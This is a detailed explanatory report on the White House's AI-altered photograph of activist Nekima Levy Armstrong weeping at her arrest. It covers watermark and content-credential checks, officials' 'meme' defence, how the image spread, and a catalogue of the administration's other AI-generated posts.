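But Noem's post had already shown that the altered image was an edit, so even before anyone ran a test, the chance that it had a Google watermark was well above the 2 per cent for a random upload. If that chance was 40 per cent, one alarm from the detector in the example would raise it to more than 98 per cent, which would justify a headline. The Intercept, however, had a reply from a chatbot with an unknown error rate. If such replies are right four times out of five, the first, positive reply raises the chance from 40 to 73 per cent. An equally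 reliable negative reply, with independent errors, brings it back to 40.

### Content credentials

The main alternative to a watermark is a record attached to the file, known as content credentials. These follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program records where the picture came from and what the program changed, computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the right software can then check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

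Such a record can hold much more than a watermark, including a list of edits, but it is far easier to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many platforms strip attached data when they re-save an upload. Gowal and colleagues point out that people often remove the record by accident and that removing it on purpose is trivial. A missing record is therefore normal and doesn't show whether an image was altered.

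Credentials that record an image's edits would have been of limited use here. The altered image would have carried an accurate record only if whoever altered it had cooperated. An accurate record for Noem's photograph would also have shown an edit, because someone had blurred the agent's face. Readers would have had to check what each edit changed to learn that one hid an agent's identity while the other added fake tears to Levy Armstrong's face.

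In January Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, did not expect the standard to be widely adopted for at least another year (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*). AI companies have since moved fairly quickly. In May OpenAI announced that it would put both content credentials and SynthID watermarks in its pictures, though this covers only OpenAI's own products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. OpenAI also runs a public checking tool, which it extended to audio in July. Apple is due to join the SynthID scheme soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

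Progress on cameras is more uneven. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to photographs, and that Google was extending them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Most people's phones are older or come from other makers, so most genuine footage of an arrest will have no credentials either.

X matters most here because the government published both pictures there. In 2019, when it was still Twitter, the company helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative, Adobe's campaign for this kind of record. The company left the initiative after Elon Musk bought it, and there is little sign that it has rejoined. X users added the warning to the altered image through the Community Note.

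### If Noem had not posted the original

Fact-checkers had an unusually easy job because they could see the change from Noem's post, without special software. EFF made the same point and added that the public might otherwise never have learned what the arrest really looked like.

Without Noem's post and her department's press release, the Times would have started with a realistic picture from an official account and a denial from the defendant's lawyer. An image search would have turned up no earlier version. Resemble.AI's program might still have flagged the altered image, but the Times would have had no genuine version of the scene to test alongside it, and an editor would have hesitated to accuse the White House of forgery based on one program's result.

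From Friday, the case that the picture was altered would have rested on the video. Checkers could have looked for the moment when the agent and the curtain were positioned as in the picture, then compared Levy Armstrong's face. This would have taken longer than overlaying two versions of one photograph, because her husband was filming from a different position, but it would probably have been enough. If he had not been at the hotel when the agents came, the only known recording would have been the agent's, which the government controlled.

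A sceptical reader might have followed Google's advice and asked Gemini. On 22 January, one of Gemini's answers was that the altered image was "an authentic photograph".

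## The White House's defence of the image as a meme

### What officials said and did

Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director who coordinates the White House's digital strategy, answered the critics on X just under three hours after the altered image went up, at 1:51 p.m. Eastern, judging by his post's identification number. He reshared the image with a message addressed "YET AGAIN" to people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes". He wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He ended by thanking readers for their attention to the matter, one of Trump's stock phrases.

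The press office sent that post, or a link to it, to at least seven news organisations, including CNN, CBS News and The Independent. Thompson had emailed to ask whether the White House altered the photograph and, if so, why. Marcus reported in *White House appears to admit it altered image of Minnesota protester's arrest* that The Independent had asked about AI and other editing software. Both received only Dorr's words. The Daily Beast sent a further question about the alteration and got no reply.

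Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, mocked the question. "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD?!?!?!?!?!" she wrote, according to the Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. Internet users mix capital and lowercase letters like this to imitate a whining voice.

Vice President Vance's repost of the altered image is well documented; CBS News reported it the same day. Claims about other officials are less reliable. Blavity reported that press secretary Karoline Leavitt also reposted the altered image, but Leavitt had shared Noem's post of the original photograph, and Blavity may have confused the two. A Philadelphia Inquirer column wrongly listed Noem's account among those that posted the altered image.

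The White House appears never to have deleted or labelled the post, so the only correction on it was the Community Note from X users. Officials did back down over a different post two weeks later, after Trump's account shared a video clip depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. The White House at first defended the clip as an "internet meme video" and called the criticism "fake outrage". After some Republicans joined the complaints, Trump deleted the clip and the White House blamed a staffer, Ceballos (2026) reported.

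### What the White House acknowledged

News organisations differed on how clearly the White House had admitted altering the image. NOTUS used "admits" in its headline, and Mediaite titled its article *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester*. Marcus wrote "appears to admit". The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), wrote that Dorr had "tacitly acknowledged" the change, while Thompson wrote only that the White House did not deny it.

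Most of these stories rely on the same post by Dorr, and AFP's wording fits it best. Dorr wrote, above the picture, that the memes would continue. That would be an odd reply to questions about tampering if the picture were genuine, but he never wrote that anyone had altered it. Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, reported that the White House had "confirmed" posting a fake image, but the only comment he quoted was Dorr's. The clearest confirmation came from the senior official who spoke to NBC News anonymously.

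In an email to NOTUS, a White House spokesperson wrote that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". In the next sentence, the spokesperson flatly denied that anyone had digitally altered the pictures of ICE detainees that Trump had shown reporters that week. The press office was willing to deny an alteration when it could, but it offered no such denial about Levy Armstrong's tears.

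The White House did not dispute that the tears were false, so it is fair to call the alteration itself "confirmed". But in the replies that reporters published, it did not say who had made or approved the altered image, what software they had used, or whether anyone had asked for darker skin.

The White House didn't apologise. Mike Ananny, who teaches communication and journalism at the University of Southern California, told The Independent that politicians used to find it shameful to be caught with a doctored picture. "People don't seem to care," he said. The headline writers may have struggled because Dorr and Jackson showed none of the embarrassment that usually comes with an admission.

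### Was it a joke?

Dorr used the word "meme" but left others to make the argument. The strongest version is roughly that the White House account often posts jokes, and this was another one. On this view, people who follow political accounts know the genre and would see at once that the tears were a joke. Since a joke doesn't deceive an audience that understands it, there was nothing for fact-checkers to correct.

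Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes pictures of the White House account's targets sobbing as "a house style of sorts". The best support for the defence of the image as a meme comes from Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame, who told AFP that edited images are now "commonplace in partisan politics" and often serve to humiliate opponents. He said they could be considered the modern version of newspaper political cartoons, but he saw a "notable lack of decorum" when they came from official channels.

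The comparison is flawed because newspaper readers can see that a cartoon is a drawing. This was also true of an earlier White House post. In March 2025 the account posted a picture of a woman weeping in handcuffs at her immigration arrest, redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. A photograph showed that she really had wept, and nobody could have mistaken the cartoon for the photograph. Dorr responded to questions about it with "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue", which is presumably what "YET AGAIN" referred to in January. By then he was using the same defence for a realistic picture of Levy Armstrong with invented tears.

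Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, made much the same distinction. Trump had once posted an AI video of himself dumping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. Farid told the Post that the video was "tasteless and disturbing" but "not designed to be deceptive", because no viewer could believe it. The altered image was based on a real photograph and could easily convince people, he said, and the White House had not labelled it.

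Nothing around the picture suggested that it was a joke. With its arrest-notice caption and the agent's blurred face, it looked like a genuine arrest picture, and agents had just arrested Levy Armstrong.

Deadpan humour carries no label, and explaining a spoof news story spoils it, but readers can recognise a spoof by its absurdity. The image of Armstrong crying wasn't absurd, because people often cry when agents arrest them. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that the image "looks completely plausible", and he thought the subtlety of the change made it a new level of manipulative propaganda.

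The staff may well have wanted to amuse supporters with the sight of a defiant activist in tears. That does not rule out an intention to deceive, since a prank can be funny to the people who are in on it because somebody else believes it.

Other critics directly accused the White House of deception. The EFF rejected the idea that the post was about "owning the libs", online slang for provoking liberals for fun, and called it lying. The National Press Photographers Association said that the White House had meant to mislead the public, according to PetaPixel's *NPPA 'Emphatically Opposes' White House's Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). It is reasonable to infer this intent because the edit was realistic and unlabelled, but it is unconfirmed because nobody has published the staff's discussions.

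David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, told the Associated Press that calling the image a meme "certainly seems like an attempt to cast it as a joke", presumably to shield officials from criticism for posting manipulated media (Huamani). He found the purpose of the image itself "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons.

Rand was guessing at motives and hedged his account, but the replies fit it. Jackson's post made anyone who asked a factual question look like a scold who had missed the joke. Dorr opened by accusing the critics of defending criminals. Levy Armstrong had not been convicted of anything, and the accusation has no bearing on whether she cried or whether the picture was a joke. The word "meme" came three hours after the picture, too late to help people who had already seen it and scrolled on.

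### Would the audience recognise it?

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who founded the influencer marketing firm Total Virality, gave the fullest defence of the post. He told the Associated Press that people who are "terminally online" would "instantly recognize it as a meme". Their grandparents might not, he said, but they would ask their children or grandchildren about it because the picture looks real. He thought a fierce reaction would be even better because it would help the post go viral.

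Henry's account of how the post worked is quite convincing, but it fails as a defence against the charge of deception because he accepts that some viewers will take the picture for real and counts their confusion as free distribution. His account also depends on confused viewers asking someone about the picture, and a grandparent who believes that Levy Armstrong cried, rather than being puzzled, has no reason to ask.

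The early reactions on X partly support Henry. CBS News reported that many replies to the post came from people who thought the picture had been manipulated. A pro-Trump account called InsiderWire wrote, "Great job! But why use an AI photo?" The podcaster Jordan Crowder complained that it was "Bad ai". So some habitual users spotted the edit quickly, including at least one supporter.

But InsiderWire's question counts against the meme defence, because the account was friendly to the White House and saw that the picture was artificial, yet still didn't see the joke. Others noticed the alteration by comparing versions. Anna Bower of Lawfare, for example, saw that the woman was not crying in Noem's version and asked the White House whether it had altered the picture. Replies are a poor sample of what viewers thought, because those who believed the picture had no alteration to point out.

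The account also has millions of followers, an audience much wider than people who are constantly online. It mixes jokes with real announcements, so followers have to work out from each post which it is. The Associated Press treated the tears as an ordinary factual claim in its fact check for The Journal and wrote that the administration had "misrepresented" the arrest.

### How the image spread

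The post had about 2.5 million views on the first afternoon, before Levy Armstrong's arrest video was public, and more than six million by early February.

The post could have misled many people even if most viewers knew that the image was fake. The claim that nobody was deceived is plausible only if almost every viewer understood this. If one view in twenty had left somebody falsely believing that Levy Armstrong sobbed, six million views would have produced 300,000 such beliefs. The one-in-twenty rate is invented, and a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Some people saw it several times, and many of the rest were critics and reporters who knew that it was fake.

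Critics helped to push the number up. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, explains that platforms promote posts similar to those that attract a lot of activity, which makes "ragebaiting", or trolling opponents to an extreme, an effective way to dominate online conversation. Angry replies count as activity just as approving ones do. People who quote a post to condemn it also show it to their own followers, many of whom would never have looked at the White House account.

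Fact-checks also spread the picture, because news sites had to print the fake, usually beside the original, to show what had changed. The Guardian built a slider for switching between the two. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) marked the false picture in its comparison with a red box and line. Readers of those pages saw the correction with the picture, so they were much less likely to be fooled than people who saw it on X.

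The fact-checks both helped and hurt Levy Armstrong. A correction can remove the false belief that she cried, but it does so by showing the sobbing face again. If the aim was to humiliate her, the fact-checks inevitably exposed new people to some of the insult. Ignoring the picture would still have been worse, because Vance and the White House had already shown it to a large audience.

### How Levy Armstrong answered

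Levy Armstrong's husband, Marques Armstrong, responded first. He told supporters at the St. Paul courthouse on Thursday that the post about her arrest was false and that "we have the videos to prove that".

Levy Armstrong had learned of the picture from him while in custody. She recorded a message from jail during a phone call with him on Friday morning, and her spokesperson gave it to the Associated Press. Brook and Raza reported that she said the arrest video exposed the administration's use of AI to manipulate images of her, and that she described herself and the others arrested as "politically persecuted". Her nonprofit, the Racial Justice Network, posted the video.

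Dorr and Jackson had invited an argument about whether the critics had a sense of humour. The video was a shrewd response because it avoided that argument and settled the factual question.

In an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, Levy Armstrong said officials had not seen her broken, so "they needed to manufacture an image of me broken". The edit supports her claim, since its main effect was to make a composed woman look defeated, though she could not know what the staff were thinking. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer not involved in the case, told The Intercept that the picture made her look "weak and scared".

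Levy Armstrong also used the picture against the prosecution. "They have altered the facts, just as they altered my image," she said in Democracy Now!'s *Trumped-Up Charges*. She denied that the protesters had stopped anyone from worshipping and said some people went on praying and singing. The comparison, which the White House made possible by altering the image, is effective rhetoric but weak evidence. The charge rests on livestreams and witnesses, and a faked expression in an image of her at a hotel doesn't show what happened in the church four days earlier.

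### The racial reading

Levy Armstrong compared the picture to "Sambo" and "mammy" imagery, caricatures of Black men and women with exaggerated features and darkened skin that circulated in the United States during slavery and the segregation that followed. "I felt caricaturized," she told the Inquirer, and she objected to being made to look hysterical. On the day the picture appeared, her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called it a sign of the administration's racism.

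Rod Adams, who knows Levy Armstrong personally, founded the New Justice Project, a Black advocacy group in Minnesota. In theGrio's *White House's fake image of Black activist's arrest with altered darker skin* (2026), he called the picture propaganda meant to "stoke fear" in everyone standing up to the administration, "particularly Black people". He compared the arrests to the persecution of civil rights leaders in the 1950s and 1960s. He said the attempt to frighten people had failed and that they were more willing to fight than before.

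On the day of the arrest, the NAACP (2026) demanded Levy Armstrong's release. Its president, Derrick Johnson, said the White House had shown her "in tears and scared" when she was "poised, determined, and unafraid". He said the administration "wants you to believe our community is afraid".

These readings depend on different evidence. Levy Armstrong's comparison with racist caricature rests largely on the darker skin, which an AI editor could have produced without being asked. She can still fairly object to the result, since a darkened, contorted face recalls those drawings whatever the staff asked for. Johnson did not mention skin. He objected to the fear falsely shown on the face of a Black civil rights leader, and that objection would stand even if the darkening were accidental.

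The account had earlier posted pictures of other people crying, including Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. This suggests that the staff used such pictures whenever they wanted to belittle an opponent, which makes a motive specific to Black activists harder to prove. The earlier pictures don't rebut Levy Armstrong's point about caricature, though, because a stock joke can take on a racist meaning when its target changes.

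Dorr, Jackson and the press office did not address race in their published replies. Henry's defence, the most detailed from a supporter, was about how the picture would spread.

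## AI imagery on the administration's accounts since January 2025

The White House had been publishing AI pictures for about a year when it posted the altered image. Around the first anniversary of Trump's return to office, the Indian news channel NDTV reviewed these pictures, which showed him as a gangster, a king, a Jedi and a pope. By late October 2025, Trump's account on Truth Social, his own social network, had published 36 posts that used AI, according to a count by Tuquero (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Of those, 21 flattered Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three promoted a policy. The official White House account on X had published at least 14 such posts. Homeland Security and the Labor Department also posted AI images, so the administration's total was higher.

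### Four ways the pictures differ

These pictures include both drawings and images that look like photographs. Some show invented scenes, while others alter a real photograph and keep the true details that make it believable. Their subjects range from former presidents, who can reply to a large audience, to people almost nobody had heard of. It also matters which account posts a picture. The White House's X account carries a grey tick reserved for governments, whereas Trump's own feed is full of material made by other people, which he often disowns when asked.

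The table sorts the best-known cases by these features.

| Date | Content | Cartoon or realistic | Invented or altered | Who appears | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Gaza as a Trump resort | Realistic but absurd | Invented | Trump, Elon Musk, Benjamin Netanyahu | President's own |
| March 2025 | Weeping woman in handcuffs | Cartoon | Redrawn from a real arrest | Private person | Official |
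| May 2025 | Trump as pope | Realistic but absurd | Invented | Trump | Both |
| July 2025 | Jimmy Gomez crying | Realistic | Altered photograph | Member of Congress | Official |
| July 2025 | Barack Obama's arrest | Realistic | Invented, after real clips | Former president | President's own |
| September 2025 | Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero | Realistic with comic props | Altered footage | Leaders in Congress | Both |
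| October 2025 | Jet dumping excrement on protesters | Realistic but absurd | Invented, with some real footage | Protesters, including an influencer | President's own, then an official one |
| January 2026 | Levy Armstrong sobbing | Realistic | Altered photograph | Activist under arrest | Official |
| February 2026 | The Obamas as apes | Crude composite | Invented | Former president and first lady | President's own |
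| July 2026 | The Obamas and a defaced Air Force One | Realistic | Altered photograph | Former president and first lady | President's own |
| September 2026 | Xi Jinping's arrival in the United States | Realistic | Altered photograph | Leaders and an official | President's own |
| October 2026 | A restored White House column | Realistic | Altered photograph | Nobody | President's own |

Whether viewers could believe a picture depends on what it shows as well as how realistic it looks. "Realistic but absurd" appears three times because a picture can look like a photograph and still fool almost nobody.

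### Trump as gangster, pope and developer

The early images mostly flattered Trump. On 26 January 2025 he shared one of himself in a fedora and a pin-striped suit beside a sign reading "FAFO", short for "fuck around and find out". Users reshared it 14,600 times. In February he likened himself to a king in a post about New York's congestion charge, and less than an hour later the White House account posted a mock magazine cover showing him in a crown. *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*, an Associated Press article carried by AM 920 The Answer, called such portraits "not deceptive but self-evident in their fictitiousness".

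On 2 May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Trump's account and the White House account both posted a picture of Trump in papal robes. When a reporter mentioned that some Catholics objected, Trump asked, "They can't take a joke?" He also denied having anything to do with the picture and said he thought somebody had made it "in fun", which doesn't explain how it reached the official White House account.

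Trump reposted an AI-generated video that showed Gaza as a beach resort. Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, two filmmakers in Los Angeles, made it in early February 2025 while testing an AI program, after Trump proposed moving Palestinians out of Gaza and building a "Riviera of the Middle East". It shows bearded dancers in bikinis, a giant golden statue of Trump and banknotes raining on children. The filmmakers told NBC News, in NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*, that it was satire, though Vromen also thought the proposal was forward-looking. Vromen took the video off Instagram after about three hours because some brands that worked with the filmmaker missed the context.

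Trump posted the video on Truth Social and Instagram on 25 February with no caption or credit. Avital was shocked, and Vromen accused Trump of stealing their work. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly defended the policy and called Trump "a visionary". The filmmakers had meant to exaggerate Trump's plan, but on his feed the unaltered video looked like an advertisement for it.

### Attacks on opponents

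From May 2025 Trump posted AI content more often, and by the autumn he was aiming much of it at Democrats. On 20 July he shared a video showing a fake arrest of Barack Obama. It opens with real clips of Obama and other Democrats saying that "no one is above the law", then switches to AI footage of FBI agents handcuffing Obama in the Oval Office while Trump looks on smiling, and of Obama behind bars in an orange jumpsuit. DW, the German broadcaster, used a watermark to trace the video to a TikTok account with about 8,000 followers, compared with Trump's 10.5 million.

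Obama had not been arrested, and any viewer could quickly check that. But like the altered image of Levy Armstrong, the video uses real material to introduce something false and shows an opponent humiliated in federal custody.

Trump's most widely shared AI post of that period was a video he posted on 29 September, just before a government shutdown. Set to mariachi music, it showed House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries with a sombrero and a handlebar moustache, while Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appeared to say "Nobody likes Democrats". Users reshared Trump's post 19,400 times, and White House accounts also used the video. Although it was obviously fake, the video could still mislead people about policy because it promoted the false claim that Democrats were shutting down the government to get free healthcare for "illegal aliens".

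A couple of days earlier, Trump had shared a fake Fox News segment in which he promoted "medbeds", imaginary disease-curing beds from an old conspiracy theory. He later deleted it. Asked what Trump had meant to communicate, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said he "likes to share memes" and repost what he sees from others.

On 18 October, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests, Trump posted the jet video that Hany Farid later described as tasteless but not deceptive. Its watermark credited the X account @XERIAS_X, according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025). The official account Rapid Response 47 then reposted the video without sound and with laughing emojis, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid*. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president as "using satire to make a point".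 When the singer Kenny Loggins objected to the use of "Danger Zone" as the soundtrack, the White House replied with a line from *Top Gun*, "I FEEL THE NEED FOR SPEED", according to Fortune's *White House responds to Kenny Loggins' demand it stop using 'Danger Zone'* (2025).

Before 2026, Trump and his staff had already used AI against someone who held no political office. Mediaite's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces* notes that the jet video's targets included Harry Sisson, a left-wing influencer, and that it used real footage he had posted from the protest. Sisson, who was 23, had sought an audience, though, and the video did not mislead viewers about how he had behaved.

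### The clip of the Obamas

The Obamas clip, which appeared two weeks after the altered image, helps show when the White House backs down. Trump's account posted dozens of times during the night of 5 February 2026. One post was a 62-second video about supposed fraud in the 2020 election, which cut at the 60-second mark to two apes with the smiling faces of Barack and Michelle Obama.

Leavitt said the scene came from a longer meme with Trump as "King of the Jungle" and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*. Barrow and Boak (2026), in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash*, note that the Disney film doesn't feature that range of primates. The longer video did show other Democrats as animals, including Joe Biden as a primate eating a banana, but Trump's post left them out, so its viewers didn't have the context that Leavitt's defence relied on.

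Senator Tim Scott, the only Black Republican in the Senate, called the clip "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House" and asked Trump to remove it. Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, called it "totally unacceptable". The post was gone by noon on 6 February. A source close to Trump told NOTUS that Trump had not watched the video beforehand. Trump refused to apologise that evening. "I didn't make a mistake," he told reporters, according to Michigan Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026).

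The White House removed the clip but kept the altered image, even though the image was much more likely to deceive people. It most likely removed the clip because of pressure from Republican senators, who had publicly objected to it. Whether a post was false doesn't seem to have mattered much, although the medbed video was taken down too, with no public explanation.

### The weeping woman in the Ghibli-style drawing

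The March 2025 cartoon is the closest in subject to the altered image. Both show a handcuffed woman crying, with the agent arresting her, and the official White House account posted both.

The woman in the cartoon was Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, whom ICE officers arrested in Philadelphia that month for re-entering the country illegally. She had a fentanyl trafficking conviction and had been deported before. On 27 March the White House wrote about the case and added, "She wept when taken into custody (picture attached)," The Daily Beast reported. It also posted the cartoon, which shows a stout, stern officer handcuffing her in front of an American flag. Staff made it with ChatGPT, which had gained a new image generator two days earlier. Users had immediately begun turning their own photographs into Ghibli-style scenes.

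The post had more than 51 million views within a day. *Studio Ghibli AI Generator*, Rakshale's entry on the meme site Know Your Meme, describes it as a quote post of an earlier post with the arrest photographs, so readers could see the photographs directly below the cartoon.

Three officials defended or celebrated the drawing on their own accounts. Alex Pfeiffer, the principal deputy communications director, wrote that some people were "more upset about a drawing than the poisoning of Americans", and promised to keep deporting fentanyl dealers, "even the ones that cry". Kaelan Dorr accused critics of defending someone who had "contributed to the murder of Americans by selling fentanyl". Billy McLaughlin, the director of digital content, reposted the drawing with the words "Fenty girl bye", a pun on fentanyl and Rihanna's brand Fenty.

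Dorr had less to support this defence when he reused it for the altered image. In March he could point to a drug conviction, although the arrest was over re-entry, but he had no conviction to cite against Levy Armstrong. The White House had also linked its cartoon to evidence of real tears, whereas in January it invented the tears and left out the original photograph.

The March 2025 cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez was arguably as cruel as the Levy Armstrong image. It turned a real person's arrest into entertainment in a style associated with children's films, and Basora-Gonzalez had far less chance to respond than Levy Armstrong, who was on national television within days. Critics who objected to the White House mocking people in custody had as much reason to object to the cartoon, though the false evidence in the Levy Armstrong image was new.

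### What was new about the altered image

The official White House account had already posted an image with fake tears in July 2025. After a raid on a cannabis farm in California, Congressman Jimmy Gomez accused Trump and ICE of "targeting the immigrant farm workers who feed America" and asked sarcastically how many gang members get up at three in the morning to pick strawberries. On 11 July, the White House posted Gomez's official portrait with AI tears added, according to TheWrap's *White House Mocks Congressman With AI-Altered Photo on Social Media*. The post called him "Cryin' Jimmy" and included an invented quotation, "ThEy'Re JuSt StRaWberRy PiCkErs". The same day, the account posted "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes".

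Drew Harwell, a Washington Post reporter, objected that the White House was making members of Congress appear to cry, with "no disclosure it's fake". The post already had half a million views. A later White House picture of Senator Elizabeth Warren in tears was easier to recognise as a parody because it showed her dressed as Madonna in the film *Evita*.

In the Gomez case, the White House had already used a realistic, unlabelled picture with false tears, made from a real photograph. Accounts that treat the altered image of Armstrong as a complete break with the past overlook this precedent.

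Gomez's official portrait, however, showed what he looked like, not how he reacted to a raid. Noem's photograph recorded an arrest, so adding tears to it made a false claim about how Levy Armstrong behaved at a moment the public had good reason to care about. The White House had also framed the Gomez picture with an obviously mocking quotation, which at least told viewers it was a joke, whereas it put the wording of an arrest notice on Levy Armstrong's.

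Gomez was also in a different position from Levy Armstrong. He could reply as a member of Congress, and nobody was prosecuting him. Levy Armstrong had run for mayor and led protests for years, but she held no public office, and the government that posted the false picture was holding her in custody and trying to convict her.

Among the cases in the table, only the altered image of Levy Armstrong is realistic, made from a real photograph, aimed at someone without public office and published by the official account. It is the first well-documented case in which the White House altered a photograph of a real arrest to change how the defendant appeared to behave, though an earlier example might have gone unnoticed among the many pictures of people under arrest that the immigration agencies posted in 2025.

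### More altered photographs in 2026

Trump's own account has since moved in the same direction. In early July 2026 he shared a picture of the Obamas waving as they boarded an Air Force One covered in graffiti. *Trump Faces Scrutiny For Sharing Fake Photo Of The Obamas* (Michelle, 2026) describes the picture as digitally altered. It was still meant as mockery, though, and the graffiti was a clue that it wasn't real.

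The picture Trump posted on 24 September had no such clue. It showed him saluting beside Chinese president Xi Jinping at Joint Base Andrews, the military airfield outside Washington, as an aircraft passed overhead. Video and photographs of the real arrival show both men with their wives, Melania Trump and Peng Liyuan. Neither woman appeared in Trump's version, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* also noted.

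The only woman left in the picture resembled Natalie Harp, one of Trump's aides. Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Sharing Photo With MAGA Official's Face Seemingly Edited* (2026) reports that she stood where Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, had been, apparently because someone had changed Crowley's face. The identification is based on resemblance. An AI editor told only to remove two people could have redrawn Crowley's face by accident, since unrequested changes are common, and the result could have looked like Harp by chance. The removal of two first ladies is much harder to explain as an accident. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), the White House gave no detailed explanation.

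By 15 October Trump had posted another set of pictures to show off building work at the White House. One compared an old column with a restored one. Reddit users counted the steps on either side of the restored column and found that the two numbers didn't match each other or the "before" picture. Google's detector labelled the picture "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). The detector could recognise it because OpenAI had adopted the SynthID watermark in May. The watermark doesn't show how much of the picture the software changed, but the mismatched steps suggest that it altered more than the brightness of the stone.

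Defending the altered image as a meme would make little sense for the arrival or the column, because neither contains a joke. Trump presented one as a record of a diplomatic ceremony and the other as proof of finished work. These three pictures are too few to establish a trend, and reporters write about the fakes they catch. Still, they suggest that whoever prepares Trump's posts now uses AI editing for ordinary publicity that readers would have no reason to take as a joke.

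### Who makes the posts

Many of the best-known videos came from outside the government. The filmmakers in Los Angeles, the small TikTok account and @XERIAS_X all made videos that Trump later shared, and a conservative meme maker produced the scene with the Obamas. Leavitt told reporters that Trump often posts on Truth Social himself. Harp reportedly helps type and publish his posts.

The official White House account has its own staff. *Inside the White House's new media strategy to promote Trump as 'KING'* (Harwell and Ellison, 2025) described the digital team in March 2025 as roughly a dozen people, mostly in their twenties and thirties and from outside politics, who worked under Dorr. The White House asked the newspaper not to name them. Dorr said the team had removed layers of approval to avoid the "analysis paralysis" of other communications offices. The team's rapid-response account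 posted 207 times on the day of a big speech by Trump. When a Fox News analyst praised Trump, the team cut, captioned and published the clip within 11 minutes.

At that pace, someone could well have seen Noem's post at 10:21 on 22 January, changed the face, added a caption and published the result by 10:54, though the pace doesn't prove that this happened. The few layers of approval may also explain how a picture with such obvious problems was published, although Dorr's defence three hours later suggests that more review wouldn't have stopped it.

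In March 2025, The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls* named Dorr, Pfeiffer and McLaughlin among the people behind the posts. *Trump's Meme-Machine Quits as White House TikTok Flops*, also from The Daily Beast, reported that McLaughlin had left by the time the White House opened its TikTok account later that year. The March 2025 list is therefore weak evidence of who altered the photograph ten months later.

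Other departments copied the style. In early 2025 The Hill reported that the White House had no formal process for approving agencies' posts. "Anybody can do it if they believe in the administration," Dorr said. By the end of the year the White House and agencies were coordinating more, at least on immigration. A Washington Post investigation, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), drew on internal messages from ICE's public affairs team, which had once put out routine announcements. The messages showed the team working with Trump's aides, who wanted it to "flood the airwaves" with videos of agents chasing and detaining immigrants. Given that contact, the White House could easily have received the picture of Levy Armstrong's arrest from Homeland Security before Noem posted it.

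### The tools in Homeland Security's inventory

On 28 January 2026, six days after the arrest, Homeland Security published a list of the ways it used AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that an April 2025 White House budget office memorandum required federal agencies to publish such inventories from 28 January. Law enforcement was the most common use on the list, and ICE was among the agencies that used facial recognition extensively.

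One entry, for "editing images, videos or other public affairs materials using AI", listed Google's Veo 3, which generates video with sound and speech, and Adobe Firefly, which generates images, video and audio. The department used Veo through Flow, a Google program for assembling generated clips into longer films. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, calls this the first concrete evidence that the department made public content with such generators. The department estimated it had between 100 and 1,000 licences.

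The entry's category appears almost word for word in *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the inventory of OSHRC, a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes. OSHRC listed "Microsoft 365 apps" as its product and estimated 1 to 100 users. The wording therefore probably comes from a standard form, and "100 to 1,000" looks like an option on that form rather than a count. A Firefly licence also doesn't show what staff did with the software, which they could use for minor edits such as removing a lamp post from a recruitment photograph.

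The inventory also does not identify the software that produced the altered image. Homeland Security posted the original photograph, and the White House posted the version with tears. Firefly is a more plausible candidate than Veo, which is mainly a video tool, but nothing connects Firefly to this picture. The White House had used ChatGPT for the cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez, which is some evidence about the tools used by the office that posted the altered image.

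### The case for the strategy

Dorr told The Hill that the aim was not "engagement for engagement's sake". "We're effectively communicating a message," he said. He thought the irreverent tone worked especially well with people aged 25 to 34, and said it spoke to them "in a language they understand". *Memer-in-Chief* (Devlin, 2025), a friendly interview for the conservative Daily Signal, credits Trump's team with reaching young voters on podcasts and social media instead of waiting for them to read opinion columns.

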